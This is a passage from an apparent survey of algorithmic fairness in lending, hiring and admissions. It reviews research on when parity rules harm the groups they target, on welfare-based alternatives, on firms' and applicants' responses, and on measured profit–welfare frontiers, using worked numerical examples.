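Hu and Chen's result does not hold for every way of imposing parity. Rolf and colleagues prove that when a lender can set a separate threshold for each group, parity never raises the disadvantaged group's threshold. Hu and Chen's learner has to use one decision boundary for all groups, and it works with a proxy for the acceptance gap because the gap itself is hard to optimise. Both restrictions are common in practice, and laws may forbid group-specific thresholds. The result therefore matters most for institutions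 that train one model and add a fairness penalty to it. They can detect the problem by counting acceptances in each group before and after adding the penalty.

### When the bank passes the cost to the people the rule should help

Even with separate thresholds, a rule can harm the group it is meant to help if the regulator misjudges what a loan is worth to borrowers. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) describes a regulator who assigns an assumed benefit to each loan and requires equal average benefit per applicant in two groups. If every loan has a benefit of 1, the rule is demographic parity. If only repaid loans have a benefit of 1, and the regulator divides each group's total by the number of its members who would repay, the rule is equal opportunity.

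In one example, every loan is actually worth the same to whoever gets it, but the regulator imposes equal opportunity. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends when the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Scaled up so that the counts are whole numbers, the example has two groups of 2,100 people. In the first group, 1,400 people have a 0.75 chance of repaying and 700 have a 0.25 chance. In the second, 700 people are certain to repay and 1,400 are certain to default.

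Without a fairness rule, the bank makes 1,400 loans in the first group and 700 in the second, so the second group is worse off. But the bank lends to everyone in the second group who would repay, and to only six in seven of those who would repay in the first. Equal opportunity compares these two rates, so under that rule the first group counts as disadvantaged. The bank could comply by lending to the 700 riskier people in the first group, which would cost it 875, or by refusing 100 reliable borrowers in the second, which would cost it 100. It chooses the cheaper option, which cuts the second group's loans from 700 to 600.

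Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the assumed and real benefits agree on which group is worse off before the rule takes effect. Within each group, the bank's profit is highest at the average benefit it would choose freely, and falls faster the further the average moves from that level in either direction. The common level that costs the bank least therefore lies between the two groups' original levels. The group that ranks lower on the regulator's measure moves up, and nobody in it loses a loan. The other group bears part of the cost, as group B did in the table. If the regulator's measure ranks the groups in the wrong order, the group that was already worse off bears the borrowers' share of the cost.

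A regulator does not need exact values to tell which group benefits more on average. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that if each assumed benefit is within a factor k of the real one, the rule helps the right group as long as the groups' assumed average benefits differ by a factor of more than k². If the estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5, one group's assumed average would have to be more than 2.25 times the other's before the regulator could be sure. In the example, equal opportunity's assumed benefits are not within any factor k of the real ones, because it values a defaulted loan at zero when the borrower valued it like any other.

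The proof also assumes that a loan has some value, on average, to everybody who might get one. Ben-Porat and colleagues say that they can relax this assumption, but without it more loans need not mean more welfare. Liu, Dean and colleagues had already shown that a bank that must equalise rates may lend to people who are likely to default, and that the defaults then lower the group's credit scores. In the loan example, suppose that group B has nine times as many applicants as group A, and that only about 19% of group A have a repayment chance above 0.35. The bank then complies most cheaply by setting a threshold of 0.35 for group A and 0.85 for group B, and the people accepted between 0.35 and 0.40 expect to lose from their loans.

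### A floor under welfare

One alternative is to set a minimum level for welfare itself. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* applies a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which somebody chooses the rules of a society without knowing what their position in it will be. The designer of a decision system imagines being one of the people it will judge, without knowing which one, and chooses the system that offers the best prospect.

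To turn this into a formula, each person gets a benefit b that depends on the prediction they receive and the outcome they deserved. For a predicted salary this might be the prediction minus the true value, plus 1, so that a correct prediction gives a benefit of 1. The person's utility is b raised to the power ρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures risk aversion, the dislike of gambling. Lower values of ρ mean that an extra unit matters less to somebody who already has a lot. The designer then trains the model to be as accurate as possible, subject to the condition that

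average of b^ρ over all people ≥ τ,

where τ is the floor that the designer has chosen.

Suppose one model gives five people benefits of 0.8 each and another gives them 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2, which also average 0.8. With ρ = 0.5, average utility is 0.894 under the first and 0.884 under the second, so the measure is higher for the equal distribution when the total is the same. A third model gives benefits of 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. It is less equal than the first, and one person is slightly worse off, but average utility is 0.996. Somebody behind the veil would probably choose the third model, even though the first has the least inequality.

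The floor's weakness is its benefit function, which treats a decision better than the person deserved as the best result for them. In an experiment with data on criminal defendants, where the good outcome was a favourable risk prediction, the benefit was 0 for an undeserved unfavourable prediction, 1 for a correct one and 1.5 for an undeserved favourable one. Applied to lending, this would make a loan that ends in default the borrower's best outcome. Welfare by this measure is highest when the system approves everybody. Raising the floor in the experiment shrank the gaps in error rates between racial groups, and the gaps reached zero once everybody had a favourable prediction.

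In a second experiment, which predicted crime rates in US communities, the model met high floors mostly by adding the same amount to every prediction. This raises everyone's benefit but does not change the average difference between groups.

Designers could use the same formula with more realistic benefits. Suppose a default counts as 0, a refusal as 1 and a repaid loan as 2. Without risk aversion (ρ = 1), a loan is better than a refusal for anyone whose repayment chance is above 0.5. With ρ = 0.5, the chance has to be above 0.71, because someone behind the veil would worry more about the default. Risk aversion is then a reason to make fewer loans, which is the opposite of the floor's effect with the original benefits.

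### Building a fairness measure from explicit choices

Hertweck and colleagues propose that the people involved choose the parts of a fairness measure one at a time. They first decide how to measure the decision maker's payoff and the receivers' payoff, and which groups to compare. They then choose a "claim differentiator", the feature that gives some people a stronger claim to the benefit than others, such as being able to repay. Next they choose a pattern of justice, and finally how much of the decision maker's payoff to give up.

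The choice of distributive pattern matters because equality is only one of several options in political philosophy. Maximin requires raising the payoff of the worst-off group as far as possible, even if other groups stay ahead. Prioritarianism maximises the total but counts gains to worse-off groups more heavily, and sufficientarianism requires trying to bring every group above a minimum. None of these three favours a change that makes every group worse off, so they avoid levelling down. Demographic parity follows from choosing strict equality, counting every acceptance as equally valuable and recognising no differences in people's claims.

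Hertweck and colleagues illustrate the method with a German credit dataset. A bank charges 10% interest, the groups are women and men, only people who would repay have a claim, and the pattern is maximin. The fairness score is therefore

the lower of (average payoff of women who would repay, average payoff of men who would repay).

They tried about 40,000 combinations of thresholds. Under the bank's most profitable rule, women had the lower payoff. Most of the rules on the Pareto frontier lost the bank money, but a few profitable ones achieved a high fairness score. Moving from these towards the highest profit would have lowered fairness a lot for a small gain in profit.

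The example also shows that a score covering only people who would repay leaves out the harm of default. With the payoffs given earlier, +10 for a repaid loan and −1 for the refusal of a reliable borrower, a group's reliable borrowers get 11s − 1 on average if the bank accepts a share s of them. The payoff of −5 for a default does not appear. A bank could therefore raise its score by approving more applicants, even if many of them will default, and only its own losses would discourage it. Stakeholders who agreed that defaulters have no claim to a loan might not realize that the score also ignores the harm that loans do to defaulters.

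### The frontier between profit and group fairness

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that the best rules, those on the frontier, all use a single threshold per group on the chance of success. The result holds for any payoffs to the decision maker and the receivers across the four outcomes (accepted or refused, succeeds or fails), and for any fairness score that depends on the groups' average payoffs. It was already known for several strict parity rules, and Wilms and Heitz extend it to partial fairness and to patterns such as maximin.

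The proof works by exchanging applicants. Suppose a lender accepts someone in group A with a 0.70 chance of repaying and refuses someone in the same group with a 0.78 chance. The first loan costs the lender 50 on average and is worth 150 to the borrower, while the second would cost the lender 10 and be worth 190. If the lender instead refused the first person and accepted the second with probability 0.79, group A's expected gain would stay at about 150, but the lender's expected loss would fall from 50 to about 8. The lender can always make such an improvement unless the group's rule is already a threshold.

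When acceptance harms some people, the threshold can be a maximum, so that the best rule accepts the people with the lowest chance of success. Suppose a payday lender earns 100 from a customer who keeps renewing the loan and loses 100 on one who repays promptly, after paying for checks and paperwork. Renewing leaves the customer 200 worse off, and prompt repayment leaves them 100 better off. The lender counts a renewal as success, so it prefers the customers it harms. If a fairness requirement forces it to give a group a positive average payoff, the cheapest way is to lend to the people least likely to renew. At a renewal chance of 0, the lender loses 100 and the customer gains 100. At 0.2, the lender loses 60 and the customer gains only 40, so the lender loses more for each unit the customer gains.

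Maximum thresholds look worse in hiring or admissions, where they would mean rejecting stronger candidates and accepting weaker ones from the same group. Critics have called this cherry-picking. When Wilms and Heitz simulated a population of two groups and instead counted every acceptance as equally good for the person accepted, every rule on the frontier used ordinary minimum thresholds.

The frontier depends only on the payoffs, the fairness score and how the chances of success are distributed in each group, not on how engineers build the system. An outside auditor could therefore estimate the distributions, try pairs of thresholds and see whether a bank could have been fairer at the same profit. Even a model that never sees group membership may come close to the frontier if other features reveal the group.

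Wilms and Heitz assume that everybody in a group has the same payoffs. This excludes the case of Anna and Ben, who would gain different amounts from a university place, unless the university puts them in different groups. When need varies within a group, the weighted rule with individual welfare scores can, unlike a single threshold, accept a needier person with a slightly lower chance of success. Their frontier is the best possible only for measures that ignore such differences within a group.

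### Judging by welfare or by parity

These results support the researchers who would judge decision systems by their effect on welfare. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that fairness rules can make benefits equal but say nothing about how large they are, which leaves policymakers to decide only what to equalise. They propose measuring

welfare = average of (weight × benefit) over the population,

with weights that a policymaker sets openly, for example to favour people on low incomes. They point out that plain accuracy is a special case, in which the benefit is a correct prediction and everybody's weight is 1. They also object that fairness rules neglect people's own choices. A university can accept the same percentage of minority and majority applicants while hardly any minority students apply.

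Kasy and Abebe (2021), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, add that common fairness definitions accept inequality when it follows from "merit", which in practice means usefulness to the decision maker. The definitions also overlook inequality within groups. In the table above, parity gives loans to the 150 members of group A who are most likely to repay and none to the other 650. Kasy and Abebe would ask how a system changes the distribution of welfare, and who has the power to choose its objective.

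The main defense of parity is that acceptance rates, unlike welfare, can be observed. Several critics of parity concede that welfare is difficult to measure. Hertweck and colleagues call comparisons of well-being between people notoriously hard, and Ben-Porat and colleagues consider some mismatch between assumed and real benefits unavoidable. An institution that estimates welfare itself could also choose estimates that suit it, and outsiders would find these harder to check than a count of acceptances.

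This argument is strong on enforcement but weaker on goals. Hertweck and colleagues note that choosing a standard fairness measure still involves value judgements but leaves them implicit. Using demographic parity means assuming that every acceptance is worth the same, and in the Ben-Porat example the harm came from the assumption built into equal opportunity. A rough estimate of what loans are worth would have worked better there because it only had to identify which group was worse off.

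Other defenders hold that equal treatment matters in itself, whatever its effect on welfare. Hu and Chen accept that a sum of benefits leaves out some reasons to limit inequality. A group that lenders refuse twice as often as another may reasonably feel that it has lower standing, even if the scores are accurate. But equal treatment of groups conflicts with equal treatment of individuals. Under parity, the lender in the table accepts an applicant from group A with a 0.76 chance of repaying and refuses one from group B with a 0.84 chance. Where a stricter rule leaves both groups with fewer acceptances, anyone who still prefers it has to value a smaller gap above the interests of the people the rule was supposed to help.

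Weighting the groups' welfare differently removes part of the disagreement. If the lender can make only 300 loans, group A gains 9,375 under parity and group B loses 10,625. Someone who values group A's gains at least 13% more than group B's will prefer parity on borrowers' welfare alone, and past discrimination could justify a weight of that size. If the lender can make 400 loans, parity is no better than the lower common threshold under any weighting that gives group B's gains a positive value. A large gap in acceptance rates is therefore probably most useful as a reason to look for harm, while estimates of what acceptance is worth help to choose the remedy.

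### Whether predictions should decide at all

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, question the premise that both sides share. They use the term for systems in which machine learning predicts a person's future and an institution acts on the prediction. They argue that such systems tend to fail by their own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They list several recurring flaws, including that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision, that the recorded outcome often differs from the one people care about, that individual futures are hard to predict, and that the results are difficult to contest.

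Counting welfare partly answers the first of these objections, because a welfare score is an estimate of the treatment effect. It makes the second worse, because a lender already has repayment records but has to collect data on well-being or later income.

Individual lives are hard to predict, and how much this matters depends on the alternative to using predictions. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, a lender that made no predictions would lose 150 per loan on average, so it would lend to nobody or charge everybody far more. Even a mediocre score is useful there, to borrowers as well as the lender. A university has better alternatives, such as a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, since it will fill its places anyway and many applicants are likely to succeed.

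The objection about contesting decisions applies especially to welfare scores. An applicant can show that a bank recorded their income wrongly, but can hardly disprove a prediction that a loan would make them unhappy. The problem is less serious when the institution uses the score to accept someone it would otherwise have refused, because that person can still decline the offer.

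## Theory: how decision makers and applicants respond to the rule

The calculations so far assume that the lender has the same repayment score whichever rule it has to follow, and that applicants' chances of repaying are fixed. In practice, a lender chooses how much to spend on its score, a loan changes the borrower's credit record, and rejected applicants may change their finances and try again. Because of these changes, a rule that helps a group in the calculations can actually harm it.

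### A planner who makes the decisions

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, begin with a social planner who wants the best result for society and does the selecting herself. She has a fixed number of places and data on past cases. She values the outcome of each person she accepts, such as their output at work, and may count it more heavily for a disadvantaged group. She therefore maximises

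the sum, over the people accepted, of (group weight × expected outcome).

As in Su's model, a higher weight lowers the group's cut-off. The weight does not change the predictions, so a planner who cares about equity trains the same predictor as one who does not. Rambachan and colleagues call this result "equity irrelevance".

The result counts against the common practice of adding a fairness constraint while training the predictor. A constraint that makes predictions less accurate also makes the ranking within each group less accurate. The planner might then hire a Black applicant who would produce 66 instead of another who would produce 75, which lowers output without increasing the number of Black applicants hired.

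Biased data do not change the conclusion. If performance reviews understate Black workers' output by 10 points, the planner should still train the best predictor of reviews and then add 10 to the predictions for Black applicants, which she can do only if the system records race. She should ignore the reviews only if she believes they contain no information about output. The weak point is the figure of 10, which she cannot estimate from the reviews alone. In the model, it comes from her prior beliefs.

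### A firm with other aims

Most planners can only regulate the firms that do the selecting. In Rambachan and colleagues' second model, some firms undervalue the work of the disadvantaged group, and the regulator does not know which ones. She can forbid firms to use certain characteristics, including group membership, but she cannot tell them how many people to hire from each group.

A biased firm can get around a ban on using group membership. Suppose that only a test score predicts output at some firm, and that more women than men have worked part-time. The firm can discriminate against women by marking applicants down for part-time work and claiming that it predicts output. If the regulator also bans using work history, she harms honest firms where it does predict output. Rambachan and colleagues call this the "flexibility tradeoff" and prove that even the best set of bans leaves some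 discrimination in place.

Algorithms can make the regulator's job easier because she can inspect their training data and training procedure. She would then learn that part-time work predicts nothing at this firm and could forbid its use there. In the model, discrimination falls to zero when she lets each firm use every truly predictive characteristic but bans group membership. Requiring firms to disclose only their decision formula is not enough, because the regulator still could not tell whether a characteristic is included for an honest reason.

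This strong result depends on the strong assumptions that firms obey the bans in good faith, that an audit reveals the true relationship between characteristics and output, and that the regulator wants only the choices an unbiased firm would make. It also depends on the assumption that the firms and the regulator agree on which outcome matters. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption often fails, and cite a healthcare tool that created large racial disparities because it predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their health.

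The last assumption excludes the conflict between lender and borrower. A lender could pass a full audit, because its score predicts repayment without using race, and still refuse the applicant with a repayment chance of 0.7 who would gain 150 from the loan. The audit would help the regulator estimate what a lower threshold would cost the lender, but she would need another tool, such as a subsidy, to get the lender to adopt it.

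### Paying for accuracy

A firm also decides how accurate its score will be. *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Fu, Aseri and colleagues, 2022) models a firm that can spend money on data and better models. The more it spends, the less the scores of good and bad candidates overlap. The same spending separates them less well in the protected group, which a fairness rule is meant to help, than in the "regular" group, which is everybody else. As evidence, Fu and colleagues trained several algorithms on 3,776 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper. The best one predicted repayment correctly for 73% of men and 65% of women.

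If the firm makes effort s, the scores of good candidates are spread evenly from γs to 1 and those of bad candidates from 0 to 1 − γs, where γ is the group's learning rate. With no effort, the two ranges are identical, so the score can't distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

Fu and colleagues compare a single threshold for everybody with equal opportunity, under which the firm must accept the same share of good candidates in each group. Suppose the learning rate is 1 in the regular group and 0.6 in the protected group. Suppose also that accepting the whole protected group would lose the firm 12.5% more on its bad members than it would gain on its good ones. With the cost of learning set so that the firm chooses an effort of 0.30 under a single threshold, their equations give these results:

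| Rule | Effort | Good candidates accepted, regular group | Good candidates accepted, protected group | Bad candidates accepted, protected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.30 | 43% | 37% | 15% |
| Equal opportunity, effort unchanged | 0.30 | 43% | 43% | 21% |
| Equal opportunity, effort chosen by the firm | 0.25 | 33% | 33% | 16% |

If the firm's effort did not change, the rule would work as intended and raise acceptance among the protected group's good candidates from 37% to 43%. But the rule makes effort less profitable. A more accurate score normally lets the firm lower its thresholds and accept more good candidates. Under equal opportunity, each improvement in accuracy also forces the firm to lower the protected group's threshold further than it would like, and it loses money on the bad candidates this lets in. Fu and colleagues compare the effect to a tax on learning.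 The firm cuts its effort to 0.25, becomes less sure who is good, and raises both thresholds. The firm and the good candidates in both groups end up worse off than under a single threshold.

The harm to the protected group depends on how risky it is to accept its members. If the loss on bad members exceeded the gain on good ones by only 5%, effort would fall to about 0.28 and the firm would accept about 39% of good candidates in each group. The protected group would do slightly better than under a single threshold, and the regular group would do worse. In this example, the protected group starts to lose when the excess reaches about 8%.

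Fu and colleagues extend the model to two periods and find that predictions for the protected group improve more slowly under equal opportunity, because the firm accepts fewer people in the first period. This weakens the possible reply that the rule should improve these predictions over time by bringing in more data on the group. The finding follows from the firm's cut in effort, so it matters little where effort barely changes. It also applies mainly to firms that build their own scores, because a small lender that buys a standard credit score has much less effort to cut.

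Nobody has yet settled how often this happens. In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) still describe it as unclear when fairness constraints help the groups they cover and when they make one or both worse off.

### What a loan does to the next credit score

Liu and colleagues look at what happens to borrowers after the decision. With the 75 points gained by repaying and the 150 lost by defaulting in their simulation, a borrower with repayment chance p can expect a score change of

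75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

Liu and colleagues average the change in score over a whole group, counting refused applicants as zero, and plot this average against the share of the group that the bank accepts. They call the result the outcome curve.

If a group's repayment chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a bank lends to the safest applicants first, the average change is 75b − 112.5b², where b is the share of the group the bank accepts.

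| Share accepted | Repayment chance of the last borrower | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | +10.5 |
| 33% | 0.67 | +12.5 |
| 47% | 0.53 | +10.5 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.20 | −12 |

A bank that breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8 chooses to lend to 20% of the group. Lending to more people helps the group at first, because the bank is turning away people who would probably repay. The group's average score peaks when 33% get loans, and after that each new borrower can expect to lose points. Liu and colleagues call lending rates between 20% and 47% relative improvement, because the group does better than under the bank's own rule. Rates above 47% cause relative harm, although the average score still ends up higher than it started until the rate reaches 67%. At 67% the average doesn't change, which they call stagnation, and above 67% it falls, which they call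 active harm.

Where a fairness rule puts the group on this curve depends on the other group. Suppose the bank accepts 80 of every 100 applicants in a second group, of whom 72 will repay, and refuses 20, of whom 10 would have repaid. Suppose also that the first group is so small that the bank finds it cheapest to leave the second group's threshold alone. Demographic parity then makes the bank accept 80% of the first group, which lowers that group's average score by 12 points. Equal opportunity makes the bank accept the same share of applicants who would repay in both groups, 72 out of 82. To do so, it accepts about 65% of the first group, which raises that group's average score by about 1 point. With no rule, the first group would have gained 10.5 points. If the bank had accepted only 30% of the second group, parity would have raised the first group's gain to 12.4 points.

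Liu and colleagues prove that both fairness rules can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and that in some settings parity lowers it while equal opportunity does not. In their model, the bank's own rule never lowers the average as long as the bank is choosier than the borrower, which is not true of a lender that profits from late fees.

They also find that fairness rules are less likely to cause a decline if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay. Such a bank initially lends to a smaller share of the group, so it can lend more before the lending does harm. This matters in practice because suspicion of biased scores is often the reason for imposing a fairness rule.

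Their alternative to both rules is to maximise the group's average score subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, the bank would lower the threshold towards 0.67 but never below it. This is the weighted rule with the change in credit score as the measure of welfare, and it works only as well as the bank can predict that change.

The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged on average. Later models add more rounds and let people react. Cohen and colleagues (2025), as described in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026), let loan demand and the mix of applicants change with the lender's policy, and found that fixed fairness rules can have unintended long-run effects on how credit is distributed. But Liu and colleagues cite a labour-market model by Hu and Chen in which demographic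 parity in temporary jobs leads to an equitable outcome in permanent ones. The outcome curve is therefore best read as a forecast of the first round. The direction of later effects depends on how people respond, and these models mostly assume those responses.

### Applicants who adapt

Applicants may respond to a score by paying off debts or learning new skills, or by changing only how they look on paper. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, study the honest kind of response, in which a change in someone's features also changes how qualified they really are. They distinguish three kinds of welfare:

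- Decision-maker welfare is the accuracy of the decisions, before anybody reacts.
- Social welfare is the average improvement in people's real qualifications after they react. A companion measure, safety, counts only the people who become less qualified.
- Agent welfare measures how far the system underestimates people. It is at its maximum if nobody's rating is below their true qualification.

Agent welfare is much narrower than the decision receiver's welfare. A system that gives everybody the top rating scores perfectly on this measure, and a loan that ends in default does not count as harm.

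One rule can maximise all three aims, but only under strict conditions. The decision maker has to use the true relationship between features and qualification, which is enough for accuracy and agent welfare. Applicants also have to understand the rule well enough to move in the right direction. Xie and Zhang assume that applicants see only how the rule behaves near their own position, for example which small change would raise their rating fastest. With only that knowledge, one rule is guaranteed to serve all three aims only when the true relationship is a straight line. If applicants also know how the slope changes, the guarantee extends to quadratic curves, and more detailed knowledge extends it to more complex ones.

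In one example, an employer is hiring for a junior post and candidates can be overqualified. A candidate with ability x, between 0 and 1, has a fitness of 4x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.5. The employer rates everyone by this exact formula. A candidate with ability 0.4 has a fitness of 0.96 and sees that the rating rises with ability at a rate of 0.8. The cost of changing is the square of the distance moved, so the candidate trains until their ability reaches 0.8, where their fitness is only 0.64. The employer's rule has made the candidate less suitable even though it is perfectly accurate.

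The example is exaggerated, because the candidate expects a rating of 1.28 on a scale that ends at 1, and a real person would probably notice that this is impossible. It still shows how better information would help, since a candidate who knew the whole curve would stop at 0.48, with a fitness of 0.998.

Xie and Zhang also train models with a separate penalty for each kind of welfare. On income data from California, the average improvement was 0.40 with these penalties and 0.12 with a model trained only for accuracy, while accuracy barely changed. But the model with penalties underestimated people more, by 0.21 on average instead of 0.16. On German credit data, it underestimated people half as much as three earlier methods did, but its accuracy was 0.74 and theirs was about 0.78. A formula generated the applicants' responses in all of these tests, so the results show that a designer can trade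 one aim against another, but not how real applicants would behave.

### Advice after a rejection

A lender can also tell rejected applicants what would reverse the decision, such as paying off 2,000 of debt. Researchers call this recourse. It is most useful when the lender can make more loans. Suppose that, in the earlier loan example, paying off the debt raises an applicant's chance of repayment from 0.75 to 0.82. The lender then expects to earn 10 on the loan, and the borrower expects to gain 210. If the change improves the applicant's score but leaves the chance of repayment at 0.75, the lender expects to lose 25, while the borrower still expects to gain 175. Lenders therefore have a reason to recommend only changes that make repayment more likely.

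When the number of places is fixed, each applicant who gets in through recourse displaces another. If 200 rejected students follow a university's advice and raise their grades, the university still has 1,000 places, so the cut-off rises. The students may have learned something useful, but following the advice will not get all of them admitted.

Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, calculate how much applicants lose from this competition when those who are rejected can turn to several institutions. For each applicant and institution, they find the easiest change that would get the applicant accepted. They convert the effort it takes, c, into a value, e^(−γc), which is 1 when no effort is needed and falls toward 0 as effort grows, at a rate set by γ. Ideally, every applicant would go to the institution that requires the least effort. Because places are limited,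 a central planner instead finds the assignment with the highest total value.

The test used 200 rejected people and 15 simulated institutions, which had 200 places in total, unevenly distributed. The best assignment reached 84% of the ideal value on a credit dataset and 83% on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. Moving places to the institutions that required the least of people raised both figures to 100%. With a penalty for each place moved, the planner reached 95% and 93%.

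These figures probably understate the loss in real markets. They come from a setting with enough places for everyone. When there are too few, some people go without however well the planner distributes the places. Competing banks also have no planner to assign applicants or move lending capacity between banks.

Maximising the total favours the people who are easiest to help. Khotanlou and colleagues therefore also tried raising each person's value to a power below 1, which gives more weight to gains for people at the bottom. On the COMPAS data, this doubled the lowest value any matched person received, from 0.06 to 0.12, and reduced the total by 3.4%. The measure leaves out anybody who got no place, and it counts only the effort people save. Anna and Ben would count equally if they needed the same effort to get into the university, although Ben would gain far more from the place.

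### The effort each group has to make

Recourse gives another way to compare groups. A lender may reject two applicants, one of whom needs 200 dollars more income to get the loan while the other needs 400. When members of one group typically need a larger increase than members of another, Fang and colleagues call the difference "masked inequality", because comparing acceptance rates does not reveal it. Researchers had proposed measures of unequal effort by 2019. Fang and colleagues include one when training a credit score and estimate what this costs the lender.

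They define effort as the smallest weighted change in an applicant's features that would lead to approval. For logistic regression, a standard model for credit scoring, it has a simple formula:

effort = (score needed − applicant's score) / √(sum over features of w² / W).

Here the scores are the model's totals before it converts them to probabilities, w is the weight of a feature in the score, and W is how hard that feature is to change. Effort parity requires the average effort of rejected applicants to be equal across groups.

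The denominator is the same for everybody, so in this model the effort gap depends only on how far below the threshold each group's rejected applicants are. One group's rejected applicants may be further below it because they are riskier. Fang and colleagues accept that a gap alone is not evidence of unfair treatment, and they recommend treating it as a reason to check whether the lender could reduce the burden at little cost.

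The study used 9,195 US mortgages from 2018, all of which lenders had granted, and treated the borrowers its model would refuse as rejected applicants. About 93% of both women and men avoided serious arrears, and their average credit scores were nearly the same. When the researchers forced the model to accept women and men at equal rates, the rejected women were still further from approval than the rejected men. The difference varied a lot across the five runs, so its size is uncertain.

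Adding a penalty for the effort gap during training cut the gap by more than half. Accuracy changed little, and the lender's return relative to its risk fell slightly. In a second version, a change in one feature carries over to others, as when a higher income lowers the debt-to-income ratio. Here the penalty cut the gap by more than 90%, but the model predicted less well and loan losses rose.

The effort gap can shrink without making it easier for women to get a loan. Suppose two rejected women need efforts of 4 and 6, an average of 5, while rejected men need 4 on average. If the lender also rejects a third woman, who needs an effort of 2, the women's average falls to 4 and the gap closes, but only because one more woman has lost her loan. Something like this may have happened in the experiment. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model with the first penalty rejected some marginal applicants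 it would otherwise have approved, which would explain why the lender's interest income fell. An auditor would need to check the number of approvals as well as the effort gap.

The method's advice can also be hard to carry out. One applicant in the study had an income of $92,000 and a credit score of 662, and requested a $205,000 loan. All five of the method's plans for this person involved finding a co-borrower, and the first also required about $25,000 more income and 13 more points on the credit score. Someone with no partner or relative willing to sign could not get a loan through any of these plans. The effort figures depend on assumptions about how hard each change is, and Fang and colleagues did not test whether applicants could carry out the plans.

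## Experiments on recorded data: what the cost looks like in test datasets

The calculations so far used invented applicants. To estimate the loss a rule might cause with real ones, researchers take a file of past cases, such as loans with a record of whether the borrower repaid. They split the file in two and train a score on the first part. They then assign payoffs to the decision maker and the receivers, apply hundreds or thousands of rules to the scores, and calculate what each side would have received under each rule. They plot the two results against each other, and the outer edge of the cloud of points is the measured Pareto frontier. They use the second part of the file, called the test set, to check whether the rules still work on people whose records were not used to train the score.

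The features and outcomes in these files are recorded facts. The payoffs are the researcher's assumptions, and the measured cost depends heavily on them.

### Five datasets and two ideas of justice

Gupta and colleagues ran this procedure on five datasets. They generated two by formula, one on credit and one on hiring. The third is German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications from 1994 that fairness researchers often use. The fourth has 98,859 loan applications from the lender Home Credit, and the fifth covers 4,559 intensive-care patients with sepsis, for whom the decision is whether to use a ventilator. For the three real datasets, they trained a small neural network to predict the outcome.

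They judged each rule by two of the patterns of justice described earlier, strict equality of the groups' average welfare (which they call egalitarian) and maximin for the worse-off group (which they call Rawlsian). They tried 100 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99, first with one threshold for everybody and then with every combination of separate thresholds for the two groups.

On German Credit, where the groups were women and men, the lender kept about 98% of its maximum profit with separate thresholds under the Rawlsian aim. It kept less than 75% when the two groups' welfare was made equal.

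Equality costs the lender more than the Rawlsian aim because it can require making the better-off group worse off, which the Rawlsian aim never does. Suppose 72% of men and 65% of women would repay, and the bank lends to everybody. If a borrower's payoff is +10 for repaying and −5 for defaulting, men gain 5.8 on average and women 4.75. If the bank cannot tell which women will default, it can close the gap only by refusing men. A man who would have repaid gets −1 if he is refused, so the bank would have to turn away about 16% of men at random. It would lose the interest on those loans, and no woman would gain.

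The 98% also depends on the odd assumption that a default costs the lender only 1% of the loan. A loan of 3,000 over two years at 10% interest would earn 600 if repaid and lose 30 if not, so the lender would break even at a repayment chance of about 0.05. The borrower, with the payoffs above, breaks even at 0.31. The lender is therefore far less choosy than its borrowers, the reverse of the earlier loan example, and the profit it gives up for their welfare probably comes from loans to people who are likely to default. We can learn little from this figure about a bank that loses most of its money on a default and has to decide whether to accept more marginal applicants. In the Home Credit experiment a default costs the lender even less, 0.1% of the loan.

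### Accuracy and equal opportunity, judged by payoffs

Most fairness experiments plot accuracy against a group fairness measure, such as equal opportunity. Gupta and colleagues also did this for the German Credit dataset, then calculated what the rules with the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity were worth to the lender and the borrowers. Those rules covered only a small part of the range of possible compromises between lender and borrowers, and other rules often gave both sides more.

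The most accurate rule ignores payoffs and approves loans with a repayment probability above about 0.5. In this experiment, the lender gains on average from any loan above 0.05 and the borrower from any loan above 0.31, so the rule rejects applicants between 0.31 and 0.5 whose loans would benefit both. Equal opportunity doesn't correct this, because it also ignores payoffs.

The two approaches can agree under other payoffs. Gupta and colleagues say their framework reproduces standard fairness measures under certain settings, and they don't regard those measures as flawed in themselves.

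### Lotteries near the threshold

The experiment also tested rules that leave part of the decision to chance. Instead of accepting everyone above a threshold γ, the lender accepts a person with score h with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(h − γ))).

The number β sets how sharp the rule is. With γ = 0.5 and β = 10, someone with a score of 0.4 has a 27% chance of a loan and someone with 0.6 has a 73% chance. With β = 100 the second person is practically certain to get one, so the rule is almost a plain threshold.

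A lottery between decision rules averages their results, which can help to make groups equal. Suppose that at one threshold men's average welfare is 2 higher than women's and the lender earns 100, while at a higher threshold women's is 2 higher and the lender earns 80. Tossing a coin to choose between the thresholds makes the groups' average welfare equal and earns the lender 90 on average. If the only single threshold that closes the gap would earn the lender 85, the lottery earns it 5 more.

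Gupta and colleagues prove that lotteries improve the frontier only where the frontier from thresholds alone has gaps or bends inward. When the goal is equal welfare across groups, they find that this happens if the decision maker gains much more from a success than it loses from a failure. When the goal is to raise the welfare of the worst-off group, the decision maker's payoffs must also conflict with those of at least one group.

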